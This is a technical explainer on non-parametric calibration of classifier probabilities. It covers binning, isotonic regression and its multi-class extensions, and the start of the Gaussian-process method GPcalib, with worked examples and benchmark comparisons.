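# Non-parametric calibration for classification: correcting predicted probabilities without assuming the shape of the error

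## What calibrated confidence means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, usually with a probability for every class. It is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the classes occur. If a classifier gives its chosen class 90% on every input but is right 75% of the time, a user who relies on the 90% expects 100 errors in 1,000 answers and gets 250. The probabilities are wrong, even though the answers may be as accurate as the data allow. Because the error is consistent, anyone with new labelled examples can measure and correct it without retraining the classifier.

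Weather forecasters worked on this problem decades before machine learning existed. In classification, the usual remedy is post-hoc calibration, which fits a correction to the outputs of a trained classifier. The best-known corrections assume that the error follows a formula with one or two adjustable numbers. Non-parametric methods instead infer the shape of the correction from the data. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) proposed GPcalib, a non-parametric method for problems with many classes.

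### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that distinguishes K classes ends in K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, the logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence. The formula only rescales the logits, so whether two thirds of predictions with this confidence are correct has to be measured.

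Correcting a classifier's confidence and checking the result takes three separate sets of labelled data. The training set is for fitting the network, and the calibration set is for fitting the calibration map, a function from the classifier's outputs to corrected probabilities. The test set, used in neither step, shows whether the correction worked. Training examples cannot double as calibration examples, because a large network often classifies nearly all of them correctly, which makes even extreme confidence look justified. The calibration set tends to be small. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wenger and colleagues used 1.2 million images for training, 1,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing, an average of one calibration image per class.

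### Two definitions

Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted class and C for the confidence. Top-label calibration requires that

P(Y = Ŷ | C = c) = c for every c.

Among predictions made with confidence 0.8, in other words, 80% are correct. Full calibration concerns the whole vector of outputs p = (p₁, …, p_K) and requires that

P(Y = k | output = p) = pₖ for every class k and every vector p.

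The literature has other names for both. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, call the first confidence calibration and the second canonical calibration.

A classifier can satisfy top-label calibration without satisfying full calibration. Suppose a road camera's classifier outputs 0.6 for "car", 0.3 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "pedestrian" on every image in a large group, and that 60% of these images show a car, 10% a cyclist and 30% a pedestrian. Top-label calibration holds because the top label is right 60% of the time at confidence 0.6. Full calibration fails because pedestrians are three times as common as the output implies. A system that brakes according to the pedestrian probability would use a number that is far too low, and a check of top-label calibration would not reveal the error. Top-label calibration can also hold because errors cancel. If the classifier is right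 70% of the time when it gives 0.6 to "car" and 50% of the time when it gives 0.6 to "pedestrian", and the two cases are equally common, the pooled accuracy at confidence 0.6 is again 60%.

The usual summary of top-label miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = E | C − P(Y = Ŷ | C) |

The formula gives 0.15 for the classifier with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy. It is defined over the whole population, and estimating it from a finite test set is a separate problem.

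### Calibration without information

A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated on a problem with two equally common classes, as Wenger and colleagues point out, but it is useless. Constant predictions can be calibrated with any number of classes. In *CalArena*, a large benchmark of calibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace its outputs with the class frequencies in the calibration set. The resulting predictions are roughly calibrated but contain no information about the individual input. They lack refinement, the degree to which predictions separate cases with different outcomes.

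Proper scores measure calibration and refinement together. A score is proper when its expected value is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The two common ones are the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and the Brier score, which is a squared error. For a single yes-or-no event the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

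q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p = q, which makes the score proper. If q is instead the observed frequency among all cases that received the forecast p, averaging over the forecasts turns the first term into the calibration error and the second into the refinement error. The refinement error is small when cases with the same forecast nearly always have the same outcome. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the same split for proper scores in general.

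These terms separate the useless classifier from a good one. Constant forecasts of 0.5 score 0 for calibration plus 0.25 for refinement, while a calibrated classifier that outputs 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the rest scores 0 plus 0.09. If the event is "the answer is right", the classifier with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy scores 0.0225 plus 0.1875. A perfect calibration map would remove the 0.0225 and leave the 0.1875. No map can lower the refinement error, because a map receives only the classifier's outputs, and one that merges different outputs into a single value may raise it.

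### Why training does not deliver calibration

Most networks train on the log loss, which is proper, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit their probabilities would be calibrated. A real training set is finite, and once a network classifies almost all of it correctly, it can still lower the log loss by becoming more confident on those same examples. This added confidence is not matched by higher accuracy on new data.

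Wenger and colleagues show the effect in what they present as a toy example. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and recorded its test error, log loss and ECE after every epoch, or pass through the training data. The test error fell throughout, but the ECE began to rise after about 20 epochs. Ordinary overfitting would have raised the test error too, whereas here calibration got worse while accuracy improved. A calibration map fitted afterwards lowered the ECE and preserved the accuracy.

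The same thing happens in larger networks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its log loss on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping training at the epoch with the lowest validation loss doesn't help much. Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of the log loss, calibration error and refinement error, for an 18-layer network on the ten-class version of the same data. The two errors reached their minima at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total was best for neither. They recommend choosing the epoch by refinement error alone and calibrating afterwards.

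Current interest in the subject also starts with the 2017 paper. It compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with the 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.85%. The newer one was far more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.53%, and the standard summary of the paper became "modern networks are overconfident". Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with weaker regularisation, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these were causes.

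That summary is out of date for current image models. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) already found that the newest models of their time, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters of earlier image networks), were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet and found all three underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). So it seems unwise to assume even the direction of the error before measuring it.

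A language model can also be prompted to state its confidence in words, and the stated number need not equal any softmax output. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and computed the Brier score of the stated confidence. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who always states 25%. That alone does not show that they were miscalibrated, because the Brier score also counts refinement. A perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time, and always states 50%, scores 0.25. The worst score was 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Refinement error cannot exceed 0.25 here, so at least 0.117 of that score is miscalibration. Claude Opus 4.6, which shared the best score of 0.103, was underconfident on all four types of question.

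*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test of newer models. Among several models given a chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98% stated confidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. The quiz has only 34 underlying questions and the paper has a single author, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

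### Maps with a fixed formula

The oldest correction still in wide use is Platt scaling, from 1999, which John Platt devised to get probabilities out of support vector machines, two-class classifiers that output only a score. It passes the score z of the positive class through an S-shaped curve,

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))),

and chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the calibration set. The curve is the correct one if the scores within each class follow a normal distribution and both distributions have the same variance. In that case the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is a straight line in z, and a straight line is what az + b can represent. If the variances differ, a term in z² remains, and no choice of a and b can reproduce it.

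Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as the simplest extension of Platt's idea to many classes, has one parameter. It divides all logits by a number T > 0 before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 1/K and so corrects overconfidence, while a T below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. Minimizing the log loss on the calibration set again gives T.

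The formula assumes that the log-odds between any two classes are too large, or too small, by the same factor everywhere. With two classes, T = 2 corrects the classifier exactly at 90%, because odds of 9 to 1 become odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%. But it also turns 99% into 91% and 60% into 55%. If the classifier's 60% predictions were already right 60% of the time, the correction would make them less accurate, because the same T applies to every prediction.

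The assumption has worked surprisingly well in practice. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network from 16.53% to 1.26%. It also works on underconfident models: Hekler and colleagues report that it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. Adding parameters did not help in the 2017 experiments. Matrix scaling replaces the division by T with a full linear transformation of the logits, so it includes temperature scaling as a special case. But it left the same CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 25.49%, which is worse than no correction. With 100 classes, it had 10,100 parameters to fit on a calibration set of 5,000 images. Guo and colleagues concluded that simple models correct calibration best.

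That conclusion now looks too broad. The 2026 benchmark by Berta and colleagues includes a version of matrix scaling with just as many parameters as the 2017 version and with penalties that adapt to the number of classes and samples. It ranked first on average in the benchmark's multi-class comparisons. The 2017 version apparently performed poorly because its parameters weren't suitably constrained.

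A map with no fixed formula could fit errors that no single temperature describes, such as overconfidence near 1 together with good calibration near 0.6, or a gap between confidence and accuracy that changes direction more than once. It would also avoid relying on an unchecked distributional assumption, a weakness that Huang and colleagues find in many existing methods. The main drawback is that it needs more data. With 1,000 calibration examples, a flexible map can fit chance fluctuations. It may also reorder the classes and so change the predictions, which temperature scaling cannot do. Every non-parametric method therefore has to restrict the map in some other way. Older methods group predictions into bins or require the map to be non-decreasing, and GPcalib places a prior distribution over the possible functions.

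## Binning and isotonic regression

The older non-parametric maps were designed for two classes. They take the probability p that the classifier gives to the positive class and return a corrected probability. The label y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one.

### Histogram binning

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced histogram binning in 2001 for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and counts the positive calibration examples in each. If six of the ten calibration examples with p between 0.8 and 0.9 are positive, the map returns 0.6 for every new p in that range.

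The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of examples. Equal widths work badly when a classifier is nearly always confident. If 950 of 1,000 calibration examples lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, the middle eight of ten equal-width bins share 50 examples, about six each. If a bin is empty, Berta and colleagues use the share of positives in the whole calibration set. Ten equal-count bins would hold 100 examples each, but those covering the sparse middle would be very wide. With the 950 split evenly between the two ends, one bin would run from about 0.5 to beyond 0.9, so forecasts of 0.55 and 0.91 could get the same output.

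Wider bins reduce chance error because they hold more examples, but they also merge cases that differ. With 6 positives out of 10 examples, the standard error of the estimated share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, so the true share could easily be 0.45 or 0.75. Merging adds a different error. If the true share rises steadily from 0.5 at the lower edge of a bin to 0.7 at the upper edge, an output of 0.6 is calibrated for the bin as a whole, but the lost refinement adds 0.0033 to the Brier score. Cutting the bin in half removes three quarters of that loss but doubles the expected squared error from chance. In this example, the cut lowers the expected score only if the bin holds roughly 100 examples or more. For a calibration set of 1,000, this suggests about ten bins, which is also the number in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues.

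Binning can change the order of the predictions. If 6 of 10 examples with predictions between 0.8 and 0.9 are positive, but only 5 of 10 with predictions above 0.9 are, the higher predictions get the lower corrected probability. The outputs also jump at the bin edges, so 0.899 and 0.901 may get quite different corrections.

Bayesian binning into quantiles, or BBQ, avoids committing to one number of bins. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht proposed it in 2015. It fits many equal-count binnings and averages their outputs, weighting each binning M by its posterior probability given the calibration data D:

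weight of M ∝ P(M) · P(D | M)

As Wenger and colleagues describe it, P(M) is the same for every binning, so only the second factor, the marginal likelihood, matters. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over all the positive shares each bin might have. It has a closed form under parametric assumptions about how the labels arise. For instance, if every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the labels are seen, a bin with s positives and f negatives contributes the factor s! f! / (s + f + 1)!.

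Eight examples can be put in a single bin or in two bins of four. If the lower four are all negative and the upper four all positive, the marginal likelihood is 1/630 for one bin and 1/25 for two. The two-bin version gets 96% of the weight, and the averaged outputs are 0.02 and 0.98. If each half instead contains two positives, the marginal likelihoods are 1/630 and 1/900, and the single bin gets 59% of the weight. The formula therefore gives more weight to the simpler binning when both halves have the same share of positives, without any explicit penalty for complexity. The averaged map is still a step function, with more and smaller steps, and it can still decrease as the score rises.

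### Isotonic regression

Zadrozny and Elkan's second method, from 2002, lets the data choose the bins. Isotonic regression finds the map m that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − m(pᵢ))²

over all non-decreasing functions m. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, published in 1955, solves this problem exactly. It sorts the calibration examples by p and treats each label as a block of its own. Wherever a block has a higher average than the block to its right, the algorithm merges the two and replaces both values with their joint average. It repeats this until no such pair remains.

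Suppose five examples have probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair, 0 and 1, is in order. The second and third labels, 1 and 0, are not, so they merge into a block with the value 0.5. This block lies above the 0 to its left and below the 1 to its right, and the algorithm stops at

0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

With isotonic regression, the user has no bins or other settings to choose, and the running time after sorting is proportional to the number of examples. Arad and Rosset (2025) point out in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* that the same solution also minimises every other proper score, including the log loss.

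Each block outputs the average label of its members, which makes isotonic regression a form of binning. In *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) show that a binning is exactly calibrated on the data used to fit it if and only if every bin outputs this average. Isotonic regression also can't increase the squared error on the calibration set, since leaving every p unchanged is one of the non-decreasing maps it considers. Neither result is guaranteed to hold on new data.

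The method also depends on the classifier ranking cases correctly. If cases scored 0.7 are positive more often than cases scored 0.8, the best non-decreasing map gives both the same value.

The five-example fit already shows two defects. The first is that it creates ties: the map returns 0.5 for both 0.4 and 0.6, so part of the classifier's ranking is lost. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2024), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, proved that the fit preserves the convex hull of the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of positives that a threshold accepts against the share of negatives it accepts, and its hull marks the best trade-offs available from thresholds and random mixtures of them. The fit still loses the order within a block, which matters to users who need a strict ranking.

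The more serious defect is overconfidence at the ends of the range. Two positive examples were enough for the map to output 1 for every p from 0.7 upwards. The top block gets the value 1 whenever the highest-scored calibration example is positive, which happens nine times out of ten if the true probability there is 0.9. A single negative case in that region then has an infinite log loss. Implementations usually avoid the infinity by adding a small constant, but this leaves nearly all of the overconfidence in place.

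Allikivi and Kull (2019), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Isotonic Calibration*, found the same tendency in isotonic regression and in ENIR, an ensemble method that penalizes decreases in the map rather than forbidding them. Label smoothing, which moves the labels slightly inwards from 0 and 1 before the fit, improved the calibration of both methods in more than 90% of the cases they studied. With smoothed labels of 0.1 and 0.9, the five-example fit becomes 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9. But smoothing also lowers confidence where it was already too low, and it doesn't remove the steps in the fitted map.

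### Repairing the steps and the ends

Centered isotonic regression reduces the ties by assigning each block's value only to the block's average p and drawing straight lines between these centres. In the example, the centres are (0.2, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 1). An input of 0.4 now gives 0.33 and an input of 0.6 gives 0.67, so the map keeps the classifier's order between them. The map stays flat beyond the outermost centres, so an input of 0.9 still gives 1.

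Venn-Abers predictors deal with the ends by asking how much one more example could change the fit. For each new case the method adds its p to the calibration set twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1, and runs isotonic regression both times. The two fits give the new case the values p₀ and p₁. Take a new case with p = 0.95. With label 0 added, the last three labels are 1, 1, 0 and merge into a block worth 2/3. With label 1 added, the value is 1. A user can keep the interval from 0.67 to 1 as a measure of uncertainty, or combine its ends into a single probability, for which Berta and colleagues use

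p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 1 / (1 − 0.67 + 1) = 0.75.

This is a much more sensible estimate than 1 when there are two positive examples. As the calibration set grows, adding one label changes the fit less, and the interval usually narrows. The interval also has a validity guarantee, which isotonic regression alone lacks.

Allikivi and Kull's proposal, Bayesian isotonic calibration, treats the entire map as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution over non-decreasing maps made of straight segments, draws maps at random, and uses the calibration labels to approximate the average map under the posterior. Many maps that end below 1 are compatible with two positive examples, so averaging pulls the end value down. For example, with a single unknown frequency and a uniform prior, two positives out of two give a posterior mean of 0.75. Averaging also smooths the steps, because different sampled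 maps bend in different places. In Allikivi and Kull's experiments, the method was on average better calibrated than isotonic regression and ENIR. It handles only two classes.

### From two classes to many

The standard way to use a binary map with K classes is one-vs-all. For class k, the method relabels the calibration set as "k" or "not k" and fits a binary map gₖ to the classifier's probability pₖ. A new prediction passes through all K maps. Their outputs need not sum to 1, so the last step divides by the sum:

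qₖ = gₖ(pₖ) / (g₁(p₁) + … + g_K(p_K))

This last step can undo the calibration. If three maps return 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the sum is 1.2, and dividing by it gives final probabilities of 0.5, 0.42 and 0.08. But if the first class occurs in 60% of the cases where its map returns 0.6, then 0.6 was the correct probability, and the division replaced it with 0.5.

One-vs-all also ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Arad and Rosset compare the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The first puts the remaining 0.2 on one class and the second splits it evenly between two, but g₁ receives 0.8 both times and must return the same value. That is correct only if the other probabilities carry no further information about the first class.

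Lack of data is a bigger problem than either of these when there are many classes. With 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 equally common classes, roughly the ImageNet setting of Wenger and colleagues, each binary map is fitted to an average of one positive example and 999 negative ones. If the images are a random sample, about 37% of the classes have no positive example, and another 37% have exactly one.

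For a class without positives, isotonic regression returns 0 whatever the network's output. With one positive, the result depends on where that image ranks. If it has the highest probability for its class, the map returns 1 from that point upwards. If four negative images rank above it, the algorithm merges all five and returns 0.2. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to the correct class A and 0.08 to class B. Class A has no calibration image, so its map returns 0. Class B has one, with p = 0.05, and no other calibration image has a higher probability for B, so its map returns 1. If the remaining classes come out at 0, the final probability of B is 100%, and the correction has made a correct prediction wrong. All 1,000 maps can also return 0, which makes the division undefined.

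Equal-count binning fails in a different way. With ten bins, each class's top bin holds 100 images, typically including all the images that belong to the class. A class with one calibration image therefore gets 1/100 in its top bin, and a class with three gets 3/100. The top bin may begin at a tiny probability, so the map no longer distinguishes 0.9 from 0.001. An average image falls in the top bin of about 100 of the 1,000 classes, and the prediction is whichever of these has the most calibration images, with a confidence of a few per cent. On ImageNet itself, Berta and colleagues found that every one-vs-all binning or isotonic map they tested made the network's predictions worse.

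The same problem can arise with only ten classes if the data are skewed. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration*, studied federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. They spread CIFAR-10 over 100 devices so that each had a very uneven mix of classes, and ten devices at a time sent their counts of positives and negatives per bin. Maps that devices fitted to their own data raised accuracy on that data but lowered it on the full data. A central map built from only a few rounds of counts also lowered accuracy. Maddock and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by changing how the server weights the binning correction.

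### Sharing one map between the classes

One way to address the shortage of data is to fit a single map for all classes. Flattened isotonic regression, which Arad and Rosset describe as the limiting case of earlier work on sharing maps between similar classes, puts every pair of a class probability and a yes-or-no label into one binary problem. In the ImageNet example this gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are positive. The method then applies the map to each class probability and divides the results by their sum, as before. Because the same non-decreasing function acts on all classes, it cannot reverse their order, though it can create ties. However, the method assumes that the classifier's error has the same shape for every class.

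The flattened fit still ignores the division that comes after it. Arad and Rosset's first new method, normalization-aware flattened isotonic regression or NA-FIR, includes the division in the fit. It looks for the non-decreasing function g that minimises the log loss of the final probabilities,

−Σᵢ log [ g(pᵢ,yᵢ) / (g(pᵢ,₁) + … + g(pᵢ,K)) ],

where pᵢ,ₖ is the probability of class k for example i and yᵢ is the true class. Temperature scaling is the special case g(p) = p^(1/T), since dividing the logits by T raises every probability to the power 1/T before renormalisation. NA-FIR keeps that structure and drops the power law.

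The new problem is not convex, so pool-adjacent-violators cannot solve it. The method therefore starts from the algorithm's solution to the flattened problem, with large blocks split if a finer map is wanted. A random search then picks one block at a time, moves its value up or down by a small step and checks that the order still holds. It keeps every change that improves the fit and occasionally accepts one that does not, to escape poor local solutions. The search is not guaranteed to find the best g.

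Their second method, sorted cumulative isotonic regression (SCIR), uses binary labels for whether the true class is among the r most probable ones, rather than whether it is class k. Suppose the prediction is (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and the third class is the true one. The sorted probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the running totals for the top one, two and three classes are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The true class ranks second, so the corresponding labels are 0, 1 and 1. SCIR fits one function g(total, r), non-decreasing in both arguments, to the labels from all predictions. It then recovers each class's probability by subtraction. For example, the first class ranks third, so its corrected probability is g(0.9, 3) − g(0.7, 2).

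For r = 1, the target is whether the top label is right, so SCIR fits top-label calibration almost directly. The subtraction is its weak point. If g returns 0.5, 0.9 and 0.92 for the three totals, the four classes get 0.5, 0.4, 0.02 and 0.08, which reverses the order of the last two. If two neighbouring totals get the same value, the class between them gets 0, apart from a small added constant.

Arad and Rosset tested both methods on 75 models and seven data sets, four of images and three of text. They ranked eight options for each model, including no correction at all, and averaged the ranks. For the log loss, with 1 the best possible rank and 8 the worst, four of the data sets came out as follows:

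| Data set | NA-FIR | SCIR | Flattened isotonic | One-vs-all isotonic | Temperature scaling | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Food-101 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 7.6 |

One-vs-all isotonic regression ranked last for every ImageNet model, while the flattened version ranked second for every one. Most of that difference comes from sharing the map, and including the division in the fit adds a smaller gain. The gain does not extend to every data set. Temperature scaling did best on Food-101, and matrix scaling had the best average rank, 1.5, on the Yelp reviews, which have plenty of examples per class.

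The ranking also depends on the measure. SCIR did best on top-label ECE for all the CIFAR-10 models and 85% of the CIFAR-100 models, but it was mediocre on log loss, which Arad and Rosset attribute to its near-zero probabilities. Its advantage on CIFAR-100 was largest for strongly overconfident networks and modest for newer transformers. NA-FIR and SCIR are also slower than temperature scaling, which takes seconds. On ImageNet, NA-FIR took about 15 minutes and SCIR about two hours.

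### Monotone maps between vectors

Even these methods apply isotonic regression to single numbers or running totals. A fully multi-class version needs a definition of "non-decreasing" for a map from vectors to vectors, and vectors have no natural order. Requiring every output to rise with every input would rule out even the softmax, because raising one logit lowers the probabilities of all the other classes.

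Bao, Eshraghi and Wang (2026), in *Brenier Isotonic Regression*, use cyclic monotonicity instead. Take any group of inputs z₁, …, z_m with outputs u₁, …, u_m, and pass the outputs one place round the circle, so that z₁ gets u₂, z₂ gets u₃, and z_m gets u₁. The map is cyclically monotone if this never reduces the total squared distance between inputs and outputs. For two points the condition simplifies to

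(z₁ − z₂) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0,

which for single numbers means that the larger input has the larger output, or an equal one. The softmax satisfies the general condition.

Checking every possible group would be impractical, but optimal transport makes this unnecessary. A transport problem moves a set of points onto a set of targets, and when it minimizes the total squared distance, the solution is always cyclically monotone. Brenier isotonic regression starts with k probability vectors as candidate outputs. It solves the transport problem from the calibration predictions to these vectors, compares the result with the true labels, adjusts the vectors to reduce the squared error, and repeats. The solution divides the space of predictions into regions, and new predictions in the same region get the same output vector. The method therefore bins whole probability vectors, using regions whose shape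 depends on the data. Bao and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to ordinary isotonic regression when the predictions are single numbers and k has no limit.

They tested Brenier isotonic regression on six small data sets with a neural network and a linear support vector machine, and measured the error of the full probability vector, which can be as large as 2. For the network on the balance-scale data, the error fell from 0.244 to 0.061 with k = 15, compared with 0.139 for one-vs-all isotonic regression and 0.177 for temperature scaling. For the same network on the car data, one-vs-all isotonic regression did better, with an error of 0.034 compared with 0.040 at best for Brenier isotonic regression. Some errors stayed large. For example, the network's error on the Cleveland data fell from 0.914 to 0.519.

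The closest rival was iterative recursive partitioning, a multi-class method from the 2024 paper by Berta and colleagues. It often had a much lower calibration error, for instance 0.009 against 0.308 for the support vector machine on the vehicle data. But its accuracy was no longer competitive, so part of that advantage probably comes from merging predictions that should have stayed separate. Bao and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own method, whose calibration error on the balance-scale network fell at very small k. They do not count this as genuine calibration.

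Brenier isotonic regression is still impractical for large problems. Fitting it requires solving the transport problem many times, and each solution takes time proportional to the cube of the number of calibration examples if k is equally large. A smaller k is faster, but k usually has to exceed the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 calibration images, that leaves less than one image per output vector. Independent tests are also missing. Berta and colleagues left Brenier isotonic regression out of their 2026 benchmark because it was too slow, and they left out NA-FIR and SCIR because they found no public implementation.

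## The Gaussian-process calibration map

Wenger and colleagues set four requirements for GPcalib. It had to handle many classes without combining separate binary maps. It had to work with any classifier that scores every class, including decision forests and boosting models as well as neural networks. It had to assume as little as possible about the shape of the correction. It also had to be able to use prior knowledge, in particular that many classifiers need little correction.

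The last two requirements conflict when the calibration set is small, because a flexible map can fit chance fluctuations and a more constrained one may miss a real error. GPcalib handles this with a prior distribution over functions. The prior allows every smooth shape but gives higher probability to those close to no correction, so larger corrections need evidence from the calibration labels.

### One function for every class

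GPcalib applies a single function g to each of the classifier's K scores and puts the results through the softmax:

v(z)ₖ = exp(g(zₖ)) / (exp(g(z₁)) + … + exp(g(z_K)))

Here z₁, …, z_K are the classifier's scores, either logits or probabilities, and v(z)ₖ is the corrected probability of class k. The function g is latent because the calibration labels show only which class occurred, not the values of g.

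Standard Gaussian-process classification uses K latent functions for K classes. With 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, each function would have about one image of its own class to learn from, whereas GPcalib fits a single shared g to all 1,000. Flattened isotonic regression also uses one map for all classes, for the same reason. Arad and Rosset's later NA-FIR has nearly the same form as GPcalib, with a non-decreasing step function in place of exp(g).

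GPcalib's calibration map includes the softmax, so GPcalib fits g to the final probabilities. These always sum to 1, so they need no separate division afterwards that could undo the calibration. The first class can get different corrected probabilities in the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), because its own term, exp(g(0.8)), is the same in both but the other terms in the softmax denominator differ. In one-vs-all calibration, such a difference can come only from the final division, which is not taken into account when the separate maps are fitted.

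The effect of g is easiest to see in the odds between two classes:

v(z)ⱼ / v(z)ₖ = exp(g(zⱼ) − g(zₖ))

The calibrated probabilities depend only on differences between values of g, so the slope of g affects them but adding a constant to g does not. If the inputs are logits, a slope of 1 leaves the odds between two classes unchanged. A slope below 1 moves the odds closer to even, which corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 moves them further from even.

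### Temperature scaling as a special case

When the inputs are logits, temperature scaling is the special case g(z) = z/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. A curved g can correct high and low scores differently.

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 4, 2 and 0. The table compares the uncorrected softmax, temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, and one possible curved g.

| Map | g(4), g(2), g(0) | First class | Second class | Third class |
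|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Curved g | 2.8, 2, 0 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Both corrections lower the top confidence to about two thirds, so a check of top-label calibration would hardly distinguish them. But temperature scaling gives the third class more than twice as much probability as the curved g does, which matters if that class is the dangerous one.

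No other temperature would reproduce the last row. The three logits are equally spaced, so for every T the odds of the first class against the second equal those of the second against the third. With the curved g, the two odds are about 2.2 and 7.4.

The same curve does not change a less confident prediction. For the logits 2, 0 and 0, the softmax gives 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The curved g keeps these probabilities because g(2) = 2 and g(0) = 0, while T = 2 lowers the top one to 0.58. If the network is overconfident at high logits but well calibrated at lower ones, the curve can correct the more confident prediction without making this one worse.

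The straight line represents temperature scaling only for logits. For probabilities, the equivalent function is g(p) = ln(p)/T. Wenger and colleagues instead applied temperature scaling directly to the probabilities in their experiments with forests and boosting models, which amounts to g(p) = p/T. With ten classes and T = 1, this map turns a prediction of 100% for one class into 23%, although T = 1 should leave predictions unchanged. Wenger and colleagues note that temperature scaling was not designed for such inputs. Their comparisons on these classifiers may therefore understate how well temperature scaling works on log probabilities.

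### A distribution over functions

Fitting g without a fixed formula requires specifying which functions are plausible before seeing the labels, and a Gaussian process is one way to do this. In the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2005) define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution.

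GPcalib treats the values of g at any finite list of scores as random variables with a joint normal distribution. For the scores 0, 2 and 4, these variables are g(0), g(2) and g(4). A mean function and a kernel determine all these distributions. The mean function μ(z) gives the expected value of g at each score z. The kernel k(z, z′) gives the covariance between g(z) and g(z′), so it determines how strongly the value at one score constrains the value at another.

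One can draw a function from a Gaussian process by choosing a fine grid of scores, computing the mean and covariance at the grid points, drawing one Gaussian random vector with that mean and covariance, and joining up its values. Each draw gives a different curve. If the kernel assigns a high covariance to neighbouring scores, the curves are smooth, because g(2.0) and g(2.1) can hardly differ.

Data then narrow down the distribution. If the values of g at some scores were observable, one could picture this as drawing many curves and throwing away those that miss the observations, and a closed formula gives the result directly. GPcalib has only class labels, so no curve is definitely wrong. Instead, each curve gets a weight equal to its prior probability times the probability that it assigns to the labels in the calibration set,

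v(z)_y multiplied over all calibration examples,

where y is the true class of each example. A curve that often gives the true class a low probability loses weight. The resulting posterior distribution has no closed formula, and GPcalib approximates it by variational inference.

### The prior mean

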